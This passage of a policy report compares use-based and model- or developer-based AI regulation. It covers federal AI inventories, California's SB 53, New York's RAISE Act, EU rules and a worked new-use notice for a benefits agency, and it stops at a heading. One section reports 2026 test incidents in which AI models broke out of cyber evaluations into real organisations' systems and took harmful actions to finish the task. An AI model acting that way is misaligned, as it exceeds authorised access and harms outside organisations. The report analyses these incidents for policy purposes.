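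The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories. Other agencies may leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. They may also withhold sensitive entries from the public version, but they may not do so to avoid embarrassment or to conceal inefficiency or lawbreaking.

Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 105 per cent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 per cent, because they use different 2024 totals (1,757 and roughly 2,130, respectively). Much of the recent growth has come from generative AI. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that generative AI uses at the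 11 agencies reviewed rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

Some of the increase reflects better reporting rather than more use of AI. The number of uses NASA listed rose from 18 to 425 in a year. The agency told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much, and that it had begun to list research and development projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The 2024 inventory had therefore greatly understated how much AI NASA used.

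Nobody seems to have checked thoroughly what else is missing. In an earlier audit of 23 agencies, GAO told 15 of them to add required information to their inventories and make sure their data followed the guidance. Because that audit compared the entries with the reporting rules, it was good at finding incomplete entries but could easily miss uses that an agency never entered. Brookings also notes that the inventories don't account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting programme launched in 2025.

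### High-impact uses

The strictest federal rules apply to "high-impact" uses, a category that in 2025 replaced separate labels for uses affecting people's rights and uses affecting their safety. The old rules covered an AI system if it "significantly influenced" an outcome, while the new ones cover it only if it is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. If an official reads an AI system's recommendation and then considers other evidence, the agency can argue that the AI was not the principal basis.

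For each high-impact use in operation, the agency must report whether it tested the system beforehand, assessed its impact and obtained an independent review. Other questions cover monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum safeguards or stop the use.

An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must explain the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish the number of safeguards it has waived.

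Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, about 12 per cent of the total. In 2024, 351 uses, or 16.5 per cent, had fallen into the older categories. Among the entries Brookings could match across the two years, 175 uses from the older categories had become high-impact and 32 had lost their special status. In more than half of those 32 cases, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The downgraded uses included software that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency, where a wrong ranking could matter a great deal even if an agent made the final decision.

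Agencies also listed 110 uses that the rules presumed to be high-impact but that the agencies had decided were not. Some agencies removed the high-impact label around the time of the April deadline. These decisions may have been correct, but the timing is suspicious because removing the label also removed the duty to have the safeguards. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision process at all.

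Brookings found that agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 per cent of the operational uses they had labelled high-impact. The figure doesn't show that these systems were unsafe or untested, since an agency may have tested a system without reporting it. But a blank answer is plainly a failure to report, because the agency has already acknowledged that the rules apply. A New York employer that posts nothing on its careers page has made no such acknowledgement, so the missing information isn't clearly a failure to report.

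### Why agencies disclose more than employers

An employer in New York that decides the law doesn't cover it saves the cost of an audit and avoids creating evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. The decision is private, so a mistaken or dishonest one is unlikely to come to light. The chemical importer Wego, which allegedly failed to file notices for a flame retardant, also had little reason to expect anyone to notice until an EPA official started asking questions.

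A federal agency answers to OMB, which reviews its inventory and has a say in its budget. Even an agency that uses no AI must tell OMB so and post a statement on its website. Agencies also have less to lose than employers by disclosing an ordinary use. The last three administrations have all encouraged agencies to adopt AI, and a long inventory can look like an achievement. This incentive is weaker for high-impact uses, because the label brings extra work and might force the agency to stop the use, which gives it much the same reason as an employer to decide that the rule doesn't apply.

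But outsiders can see many of these federal decisions. Each of the 110 uses that agencies had ruled out had an entry in the inventory, so researchers could count them. The EU database will similarly include systems that providers have judged exempt from the high-risk rules. New York could require employers to file a yearly statement even if they believed they weren't covered, and a false statement would be easier to punish than a missing notice. Employers would need to say whether software had scored or ranked any applicants, as Friedler's simpler test suggests. If they had to say only whether they used a tool covered by Local Law 144, the 23 firms that told the researchers the law didn't apply to them could answer no.

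The city would still find this harder than OMB does. OMB deals with a few dozen agencies, each with an official responsible for AI, while the city would have to collect statements from private employers of every size. It would also need inspectors to check some of the statements, because an employer that now misjudges how much weight it gives a ranking could just as easily fail to mention that a manager had pasted 200 applications into a chatbot.

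## Laws that attach to the model or its developer

New York's hiring law and the federal inventory apply once a deployer has chosen a use. In 2026, several AI models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests by their developers. No employer, bank or government office had chosen the use that led to the break-ins, so requiring deployers to report their uses would not have helped.

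### The testing incidents of 2026

Developers test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by giving it practice targets on a network that is meant to be isolated. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of such a test. They had reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three similar cases, described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth.

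In all four cases, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access. A setup mistake had left the model connected, and it gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released versions, which is normal for this kind of test. One was a research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release, so it might never have had a customer whose use a regulator could examine.

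The incidents also give some support to the view that safety depends on context. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything. In terms of chemical regulation, the model's skill at breaking into computers was the hazard and the open connection was the exposure. But only the developer and its testing partner could control that exposure.

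Anthropic also faulted the models for tending to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to take harmful actions to finish the exercise. Its pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search missed it.

### Dangers that do not depend on a declared use

In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, Jérémie Harris urged Canada's parliament to regulate the model itself. He called regulating it through its uses a "losing game of whac-a-mole", because nobody can count the uses of a tool like ChatGPT. It might serve health care one day and space exploration the next. The EPA took years to evaluate 53 uses of one solvent, and a chatbot has far more.

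Harris's criticism applies best to a regulator that tries to assess every use. A legislature can list a few harmful uses, as the EU did with hiring, and ignore the rest. But such a list does little about a model that could help someone build a weapon, because that person won't declare the use. Harris limited the argument to the more extreme risks, told the parliament that other risks need rules for particular applications, and considered the two kinds of rule complementary.

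In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) compares general-purpose models to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through rules for appliances. In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national register of the most advanced models. A developer would confidentially tell the government its model's size, training data, test results, and known abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee has the right to work, and the government could halt sales by suspending the registration. A staffing agency that used a chatbot to rank job applicants would have to check that the model was registered, but it would not have to tell anyone about that use.

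Leicht objects more broadly in *AI Is Not A Product* that product regulation judges harms one at a time and has no good way to weigh them against benefits. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to a criminal. But some product regulation does weigh benefits, as the EU does for benefits to society when it authorises a use of a carcinogen. Leicht is more convincing about harms that build up across many products. If smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, a review of the first iPhone could not have revealed it, because the effect would have depended on nearly everyone owning a phone.

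Leicht also points out that product rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, a gap that matters more after the testing incidents. Leicht would aim policy at what goes into AI, including the companies that build it and the computing power they use. Leicht acknowledges that this approach would allow "some preventable near-future harms", such as scams and lost jobs.

### The case for regulating large developers

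Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that some dangers arise while a model is being trained, and that a rule about use makes little sense if the model might blackmail or defraud its own user. They also worry that use-based rules slow adoption. A company that must answer hard technical questions before each use will tend to leave decisions about AI to senior managers, but the benefits of a general technology usually come from many people experimenting with it.

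But they don't want the law to depend on properties of the model either. Shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power each time someone asked a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations, the minimum SB 1047 would have required for coverage. A law based on training compute could therefore miss a model whose abilities come from something other than training compute.

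Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a company uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model, but a failure forces it to repeat 30 per cent of the work. The total is 1.04 × 10^26 if the repeated work counts, which puts the model over the threshold, and 0.8 × 10^26 if it doesn't. Companies may also use one model to produce training data for another, and states could disagree about whether the compute used to produce that data counts.

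A legislature could regulate models that have specified dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that researchers still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them, especially during training. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, much as the FDA's rules may discourage chatbot companies from testing medical answers.

Some risks arise at the level of the company rather than from a single model, and rules about each model's properties would not address them. A company might own one model that is good at working autonomously but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might seem acceptable alone, but the two together would be dangerous. A rival state might also steal the company's research secrets, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems.

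Ball and Ramakrishnan compare an AI developer to a bank. US law regulates banks as companies, partly because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Similarly, an AI developer keeps running and changing its systems after release, and its security affects everyone who relies on them. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, can do little to make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, so a regulator can reasonably concentrate on the drug.

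Under their proposal, a large developer would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or substantially increase the risk of severe harm. Nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counted as new, so the law would avoid the kind of dispute that Inhance won over its forty-year-old process. Companies and regulators would still have to agree on what makes a capability "major", which could be just as difficult.

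### Where the entity-based proposal is weak

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one. Only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so an obvious attempt at evasion would be easy to spot.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal deals less well with companies that really are small. Under their illustrative threshold of $1 billion in annual spending, a developer that spends $900 million is exempt whatever its models can do. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, many such companies could pose a risk, and so could people who download a model and run it themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, because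 strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without agreement between countries.

They also leave open what large developers should have to do. The possibilities they mention range from publishing information to constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants. A legislator who accepted their argument about whom to regulate would still have to decide how strict to be. They deliberately set aside narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims.

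### What triggers duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bases developers' duties on both the computation used to train a model and the company's revenue. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. All developers of such models have some duties, and those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies, have more. The law also repeats the definition of an AI model that Howard criticised in SB 1047.

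Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a more relaxed view of thresholds than Ball and Ramakrishnan. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor had commissioned, they called thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to make it possible to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as its number. SB 53 partly follows this advice. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

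A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It largely decides for itself when a modification is substantial, since the law requires its published safety framework to explain how it makes that judgement.

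A customer's new use triggers none of these duties. If a staffing agency starts ranking applicants with a model it had used for writing job advertisements, neither the agency nor the developer has to publish anything. As the law is worded, the developer could even start advertising an unchanged model for recruitment without producing another report. The closest thing to a use-based trigger is the requirement that large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

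Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Most parts of the definition require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. When OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, the state said the incident did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said the governor should have accepted the stronger original.

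The law has two further gaps for incidents of this kind. Giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can send a model for testing before publishing any report. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so Anthropic could have reported its January incident in August without being late, even if the incident had been serious enough to report. For the same reason, a developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report.

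California may tighten these rules. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to recommend whether to require independent checks, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdown powers and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Audits are voluntary under a new state law on auditors. On 18 November the state released what it called its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

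New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Like California's law, the amended Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists risks from internal use among the subjects a developer's safety framework must cover. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

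The Act does not cover companies that only use a frontier model or build applications on one that somebody else developed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That exempts both the staffing agency and the software firm that sells the agency a ranking tool. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that, like the other two, centers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

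### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered in the EU but not in California or New York. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based partly on how many businesses and individuals use it.

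The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 55 refers to risks from the development, sale or use of the model, so it could cover a new use that threatened harm on a European scale. For example, a provider might have to reassess the risks if it learned that many power companies had begun to run their grids with its model. A single office using the model to rank 200 applicants would not have that effect, and the office's duties would come from Article 25 and the list of high-risk uses.

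### Three federal bills

Congress had not passed any comparable law by 4 December 2026, but members had put forward three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

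| Bill | Who would test models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding standards, tests before internal as well as external deployment, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

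The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what campaigners asked for after the summer's incidents. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen sent the Senate's leaders a letter calling for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

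But the incidents happened during testing, and requiring developers to test a model before deployment does not make the tests safe. It could even lead to more tests in which something goes wrong. The draft's liability rule might help more, because a developer that had to pay for break-ins would have a reason to check that its test network was really isolated.

The draft would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the timetable the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not begin for 18 months.

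As described, none of the three bills ties its duties to a customer's new use. A developer could complete every test in the SAFE AI Act and get permission to release its model, and the government would still not know which employers were using it to rank applicants.

### Hiring, credit and benefits decisions

People who favour use-based rules can accept much of this argument but still object that it leaves out the harms AI is most likely to do to an ordinary person. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, for example, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with certain weapons, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful supervision.

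Suppose a faulty ranking tool unfairly rejects 100,000 job applicants and each loses $5,000 in wages. The total loss is $500 million, but it would fall outside the definition even if it were ten times as large, because lost wages are not damage to property and rejecting applicants is not on the list of conduct. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without testing whether its model treats older applicants fairly.

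Many of the systems that make such decisions are also too small to be covered by these laws. A bank can use a model to predict whether borrowers will repay, and a benefits office can use a similar one to decide which claims to investigate. Such models can be trained with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, and neither organisation is likely to spend $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. A law triggered by training compute or research spending would exempt them even if they made decisions about millions of people.

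The two sides disagree less about this than they appear to. Harris wants rules for applications alongside rules for models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say that impact assessments could be reasonable where an insurer or bank uses AI to decide claims or loan applications. They objected to Texas's HB 1709 mainly because it could have applied far beyond such decisions. Leicht is more willing to leave preventable harms unaddressed, but someone who wrongly loses a benefit payment is unlikely to accept that in exchange for better policy on advanced models.

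Some faults in hiring, however, start in the model. If 60 per cent of the employers in a city use ranking tools built on the same model, and that model consistently undervalues people who have taken time off to care for a relative, those people will be at a disadvantage with most employers they approach. Each employer would see only its own few applicants, and the developer could test for the fault far more easily than any of them. SB 53 does not require the developer to run that test, because the risk assessments the law requires cover only catastrophic harm.

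## A new-use notice worked through for one AI model

US chemical law requires notice before a chemical is put to a listed new use. The laws on AI models and their developers have no equivalent. Several writers have compared AI with chemicals, but nobody appears to have published a worked-out significant new use rule (SNUR) for AI.

### Earlier comparisons with chemical law

Most of the comparisons draw on chemical registration. A blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, applies the REACH principle of "No data no market" to well-defined uses of AI such as facial recognition. Companies would register their systems, test them by agreed methods and share data and costs, much as chemical firms share results to avoid repeating animal tests. The post presents this as a thought experiment and doesn't discuss what should happen if someone uses a registered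 system for something else.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) also points to REACH in proposing national registers of the most advanced models, much like the register Hadfield and two colleagues suggested in 2023. Developers would check their entries twice a year, and any developer that failed to comply would pay a percentage of its annual turnover. Each entry would include the model's functions, but a description such as "drafting, summarising and answering questions" would cover nearly everything an office might do with the model, including ranking job applicants.

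*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) comes closest to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). It deals with models that companies use internally before release, and draws on two TSCA exemptions for new chemicals. A company may make small quantities for research without a premanufacture notice if it assesses the health risks and warns the people exposed. A company that wants to test-market a chemical must convince EPA that the trial is safe and state its length and the maximum quantity and number of people exposed. The paper recommends similar limits on which employees may use a powerful unreleased model and for what purposes. However, these limits apply to a new product, while a SNUR mostly concerns a product already on the market.

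Other writers draw different lessons. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, compare algorithms with food and drugs, and suggest that companies could report their use of computing power as they already report controlled substances. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recommends separating the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of whether to accept it. The essay also lists weaknesses in comparing AI with chemicals. The number of chemicals is fairly limited, while AI models keep multiplying, and a minor change to a model can alter how safe it is. Restricting a system that generates text can also restrict free expression, which isn't a concern with solvents.

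The closest proposal for advance permission outside chemical law is LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which suggests that Congress prohibit specified types of AI in a list of "Protected Use Cases". To deploy a system in one of them, the president would have to describe it to Congress in detail, including its safeguards, users and permitted modifications, and Congress would have to pass a law allowing it. That could work for a few very consequential government systems, but Congress couldn't vote each time a benefits office wanted to use a chatbot.

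### A benefits agency changes its use

The following example is original to this report, and no legislature has proposed it. Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model for office drafting. A state benefits agency uses it to write to the 40,000 people who claim disability benefit each year. The agency's director then decides to have the model read each person's file and determine whether they qualify. The agency keeps the same software and subscription.

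EPA has to consider four factors before it designates a significant new use. Each needs a counterpart that makes sense for decisions about people:

| TSCA factor | AI counterpart | Drafting letters | Deciding claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the chemical | People affected | 40,000 a year | 40,000 a year |
| Change in the type or form of exposure | Kind of decision | None, because an official has already decided | Whether someone receives an income |
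| Increase in the size or length of exposure | Scale and duration of the effect | A confusing letter, which a phone call can clear up | Months without money |
| Methods of making, processing, distributing and disposing | Degree of autonomy | An official edits and signs each letter | The model's answer takes effect unless the claimant appeals |

The number of people doesn't change, because the agency already wrote to all of them. A regulator that counted only how many people a model reached would miss the difference. The other three factors favour requiring notice. If a wrongly refused claimant loses $1,000 a month and an appeal takes nine months, the claimant is $9,000 short by the time the appeal is decided.

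Autonomy is the hardest of the four to measure. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes it as the basis for regulating AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates conversations with its model Claude from 1 to 5 by how much the user leaves to the model. Conversations that produced scripts and code snippets scored 0.53 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in its chat and office products. Autonomy therefore seems to depend on the product as well as the task.

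But this scale measures how many choices a task leaves open, and calculations score among the lowest. If disability claims were decided by adding up points for each impairment, the task might score low even if no official ever checked the result. For a new-use notice, it would be more useful to ask whether a person examines the file before the decision takes effect.

### Listing, notice and review

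The regulator first publishes a proposal that names the model and one significant new use, "deciding, or recommending a decision on, a claim for public benefits". The proposal includes recommendations because an agency could otherwise have an official click "approve" on every answer and say that a person had decided. After taking comments, the regulator publishes a final rule.

A rule copied directly from TSCA wouldn't cover the agency, because section 5 doesn't bind those who only use a chemical, and the agency only uses the model. The AI rule would have to bind deployers, as Canada's chemical law binds users, because the seller of a drafting tool can't describe how the agency plans to decide claims.

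The agency files its notice at least 90 days before it starts using the model. It states which version it will use, what instructions it will give, how many claims it expects, who will check the answers and how claimants can appeal. It also tests the model by asking experienced officials to decide 1,000 old claims afresh and comparing their answers with the model's. The officials decide the claims again because some of the original decisions were probably wrong but never appealed.

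Suppose the model gets 30 of the 1,000 wrong. Allowing for chance, its true error rate on similar claims is probably between 2 and 4 per cent, or 800 to 1,600 wrong decisions a year. To judge that result, the regulator would need to know how often the agency's own staff make mistakes, since 3 per cent would be an improvement on 6 per cent. It would also need to know how many of the model's errors are refusals, because refusing a disabled person an income does more harm than paying someone who doesn't qualify.

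The regulator could then make one of the three findings that EPA makes. Here it finds that the use may present an unreasonable risk, and it issues an order with five conditions:

- For the first three months, the model may handle no more than 2,000 claims.
- An official must read the file and make the decision before the agency refuses anyone.
- The agency must tell claimants that it uses a model and how they can appeal.
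- It must record every recommendation and every final decision.
- It must repeat the test whenever the model or the instructions change.

The first condition resembles EPA's limits on test marketing. The second would take fairly little staff time. If the model recommended refusing a quarter of the claims and an official spent 15 minutes on each of those files, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a year, the work of about one and a half people. The risk is that tired officials would simply agree with the model, which the records would help the agency detect. If the test implied that 600 of the 10,000 recommended refusals were wrong and officials overruled only 20, the agency would know that the reviews weren't working.

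The order binds only this agency, so a neighbouring state could still use the same model without an official checking refusals. The regulator therefore amends its rule, as EPA does after a consent order. Any agency may now use the model to decide benefits claims under the order's conditions, and an agency that wants different conditions must file its own notice.

Any agency can meet the conditions to have an official review refusals, keep records and inform claimants, but one agency's test result may not hold for another. A given respirator filters about the same share of a vapour in any factory, but a model that makes few mistakes on one state's disability rules may make many on another state's housing rules. Each agency would have to run the test on its own files and keep the errors below a limit set in the rule.

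### When one sentence changes the use

A chemical company often has to buy equipment or find customers before it can begin a new use, and it can do that work during a 90-day wait. An official at the benefits agency can begin a new use of the model by typing "Does this person qualify?" The wait is then the main obstacle to the change, so people have more reason to skip it.

An official might also try the question on a single file out of curiosity. If that counted as a new use, the agency would break the rule before its director knew. The regulator could allow a small trial, similar to TSCA's exemption for research quantities, by exempting, for example, the first 50 claims if an official decided each one independently. Some offices would then call their regular practice a trial, but a benefits agency records every decision, so an auditor could count the claims and ask the officials how they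 decided them. A manager choosing whom to interview may leave no comparable record, so a rule on hiring would be harder to enforce.

### Updated models and uses already under way

A SNUR can name a chemical once because its molecules don't change. But if the AI rule named one version of the model, it wouldn't cover the provider's next update. If it covered every later version, the agency's test results might be for a model that no longer existed. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group their models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable ones. That limits a register's paperwork, but a new model in a family could still make different mistakes on disability claims.

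A simpler rule would cover the use and treat the model as a part the agency may replace. The agency would run its 1,000 old claims through each new version and carry on if the errors stayed below the limit. This works only if the provider announces updates and keeps the old version available until the agency finishes testing.

Timing is a greater problem. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that creating a new US agency could take years, and explains that its substantive rules would ordinarily require notice and public comment. Office use of AI changes much faster. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which has data to June 2026, reports that the number of recruiting staff at business customers using its Codex agent each week had grown 41-fold since February. OpenAI doesn't give the starting number, which may have been tiny, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone ranked applicants.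 Even so, EPA took almost seven months just to turn its proposal on the plating additive into a final rule.

If the AI rule exempted ongoing uses, as EPA's rules do, it could exempt most of the uses that prompted it. TSCA began with a similar exemption for chemicals already on the market, and Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) blames that exemption for part of the PFAS disaster. The Inhance ruling later confirmed that EPA can't use a SNUR against an old process, even if the agency only recently discovered the danger.

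An AI statute could avoid this by giving existing users a deadline. An agency already deciding claims with the model might have a year to file its notice and could keep using the model while the regulator considered the notice. Claimants would remain exposed for longer than under a ban, but the practice would eventually be reviewed. The drawback is that the regulator would receive a large number of notices in the first year.

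### Criminals and downloaded models

Someone who uses a model to write fraudulent claims won't file a notice about it. Making it an offence not to file would add little, because fraud is already a crime. A notice rule is useful mainly for organisations that have an address, keep records and would rather comply than pay a fine. The list of uses should therefore leave out fraud and weapons, which need criminal law and safeguards in the model itself.

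Developers of open-weight models may not see how their models are used, even when users obey the law. They publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without sending the developer any data. If the benefits agency did this, the developer would not see the prompts or the claims, and might not know that the agency had a copy. Cloud services can also hide uses of closed models from their developers. PPC Land notes that Anthropic's usage data covers its own website and interface for software developers, which is separate from the versions of Claude that customers reach through Amazon or Google.

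*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes using the companies that rent out computing power as a checkpoint. These companies could notice a customer training a very large model, but they would learn much less about a benefits agency that rented a modest server to run an existing one, because the bill would be the same whether the agency used the model to write letters or refuse claims.

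For open-weight models, the duty to give notice would therefore have to rest entirely on the deployer. A public agency is a relatively easy case, since auditors can inspect its computers and refused claimants can ask how it reached its decisions. Unlike an online model, a downloaded one stays the same until the agency changes it, so earlier test results still apply until then.

### What providers can see of their customers' uses

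OpenAI and Anthropic already classify their customers' conversations on a large scale. In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a 2025 study with the Harvard economist David Deming, automated tools sorted messages from consumer accounts, and no researcher read them. *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts the sample at 1.58 million messages, drawn at random from more than 1.1 million conversations. About 30 per cent of use was for work. According to Gizmodo, writing accounted for 40 per cent of work messages in June 2025. Programming made up only 4.2 per cent of all messages.

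*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer view of office use by linking ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to job titles. The study used a classifier to sort 8.7 million messages by task, drawn from 973 organisations about six months after each had adopted the product. TechInformed reports that more than half of active users used it for documentation or technical writing at least once in a week. Large shares also used it for legal work and for financial or tax tasks.

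Each dataset leaves out part of what an organisation does. Chatterji and colleagues excluded personal accounts, cheaper subscriptions and software that customers had built on the models. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only personal plans and, as the company acknowledges, probably underrepresents business use. If some benefits officials used the agency's account and others used their own, neither dataset would contain all of their work.

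Anthropic now samples conversations every day and labels what each one produces. In its June 2026 report, explanations made up 17 per cent of conversations in its chat and office products, documents and reports 15 per cent, and guidance 11 per cent. The company warns that "What an output is doesn't tell you what it's for". For example, 42 per cent of translation was for work and 44 per cent was for personal use. A letter refusing a benefit would look similar whether an official or the model had made the decision, although the instructions might show which.

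The uses that matter to a regulator may also be rare. Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks on its Claude.ai website, and the ten most common accounted for only 24 per cent of the sampled conversations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that this share had fallen to 19 per cent by February 2026, based on a sample of a million conversations. Deciding disability claims would probably be among the thousands of less common tasks.

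The companies published these results in aggregate to protect their customers' privacy. But a regulator would need to know which agency was deciding claims, so a provider would have to link a sensitive use to a named customer. Outside researchers can see more detail, but only from volunteers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected complete chat histories from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had agreed to share them. A script on each participant's device removed names and contact details before the upload. People had described their workplaces, their lives and other people, so the script couldn't remove everything that might identify someone, and benefits files would be at least as revealing.

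### How many reviewers the notices would need

If the regulator received 1,000 notices a year and spent 100 hours on each, it would need 100,000 hours of review a year. At 1,700 working hours per reviewer, that would take about 59 reviewers, plus managers, lawyers and inspectors.

Both inputs are guesses. The figure of 1,000 notices is high compared with the 100 significant new use notices EPA received in almost nine years, but low compared with the number of possible deployers. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports more than a million business customers for one provider. If one in a thousand of them began a listed use each year, the regulator would receive about 1,000 notices a year. If one in a hundred did, it would receive about 10,000.

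| Notices a year | Hours for each | Total hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 300,000 | 176 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 | 118 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 588 |

Updates would add to the work. If each of the 1,000 deployers submitted new test results twice a year and a reviewer spent 20 hours on each set, the regulator would need 82 reviewers. The deadline for existing users would require even more. If 5,000 offices had already begun a listed use, the regulator would need 294 reviewers to review their notices within a year.

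Too few staff would soon mean long delays, as EPA's backlog shows. With 40 reviewers, the regulator could finish 680 of the 1,000 notices each year, and 960 would be waiting after three years. An agency that filed at that point would wait about 17 months, and by then the provider might have withdrawn the model version the agency had tested.

### Ways to reduce the work

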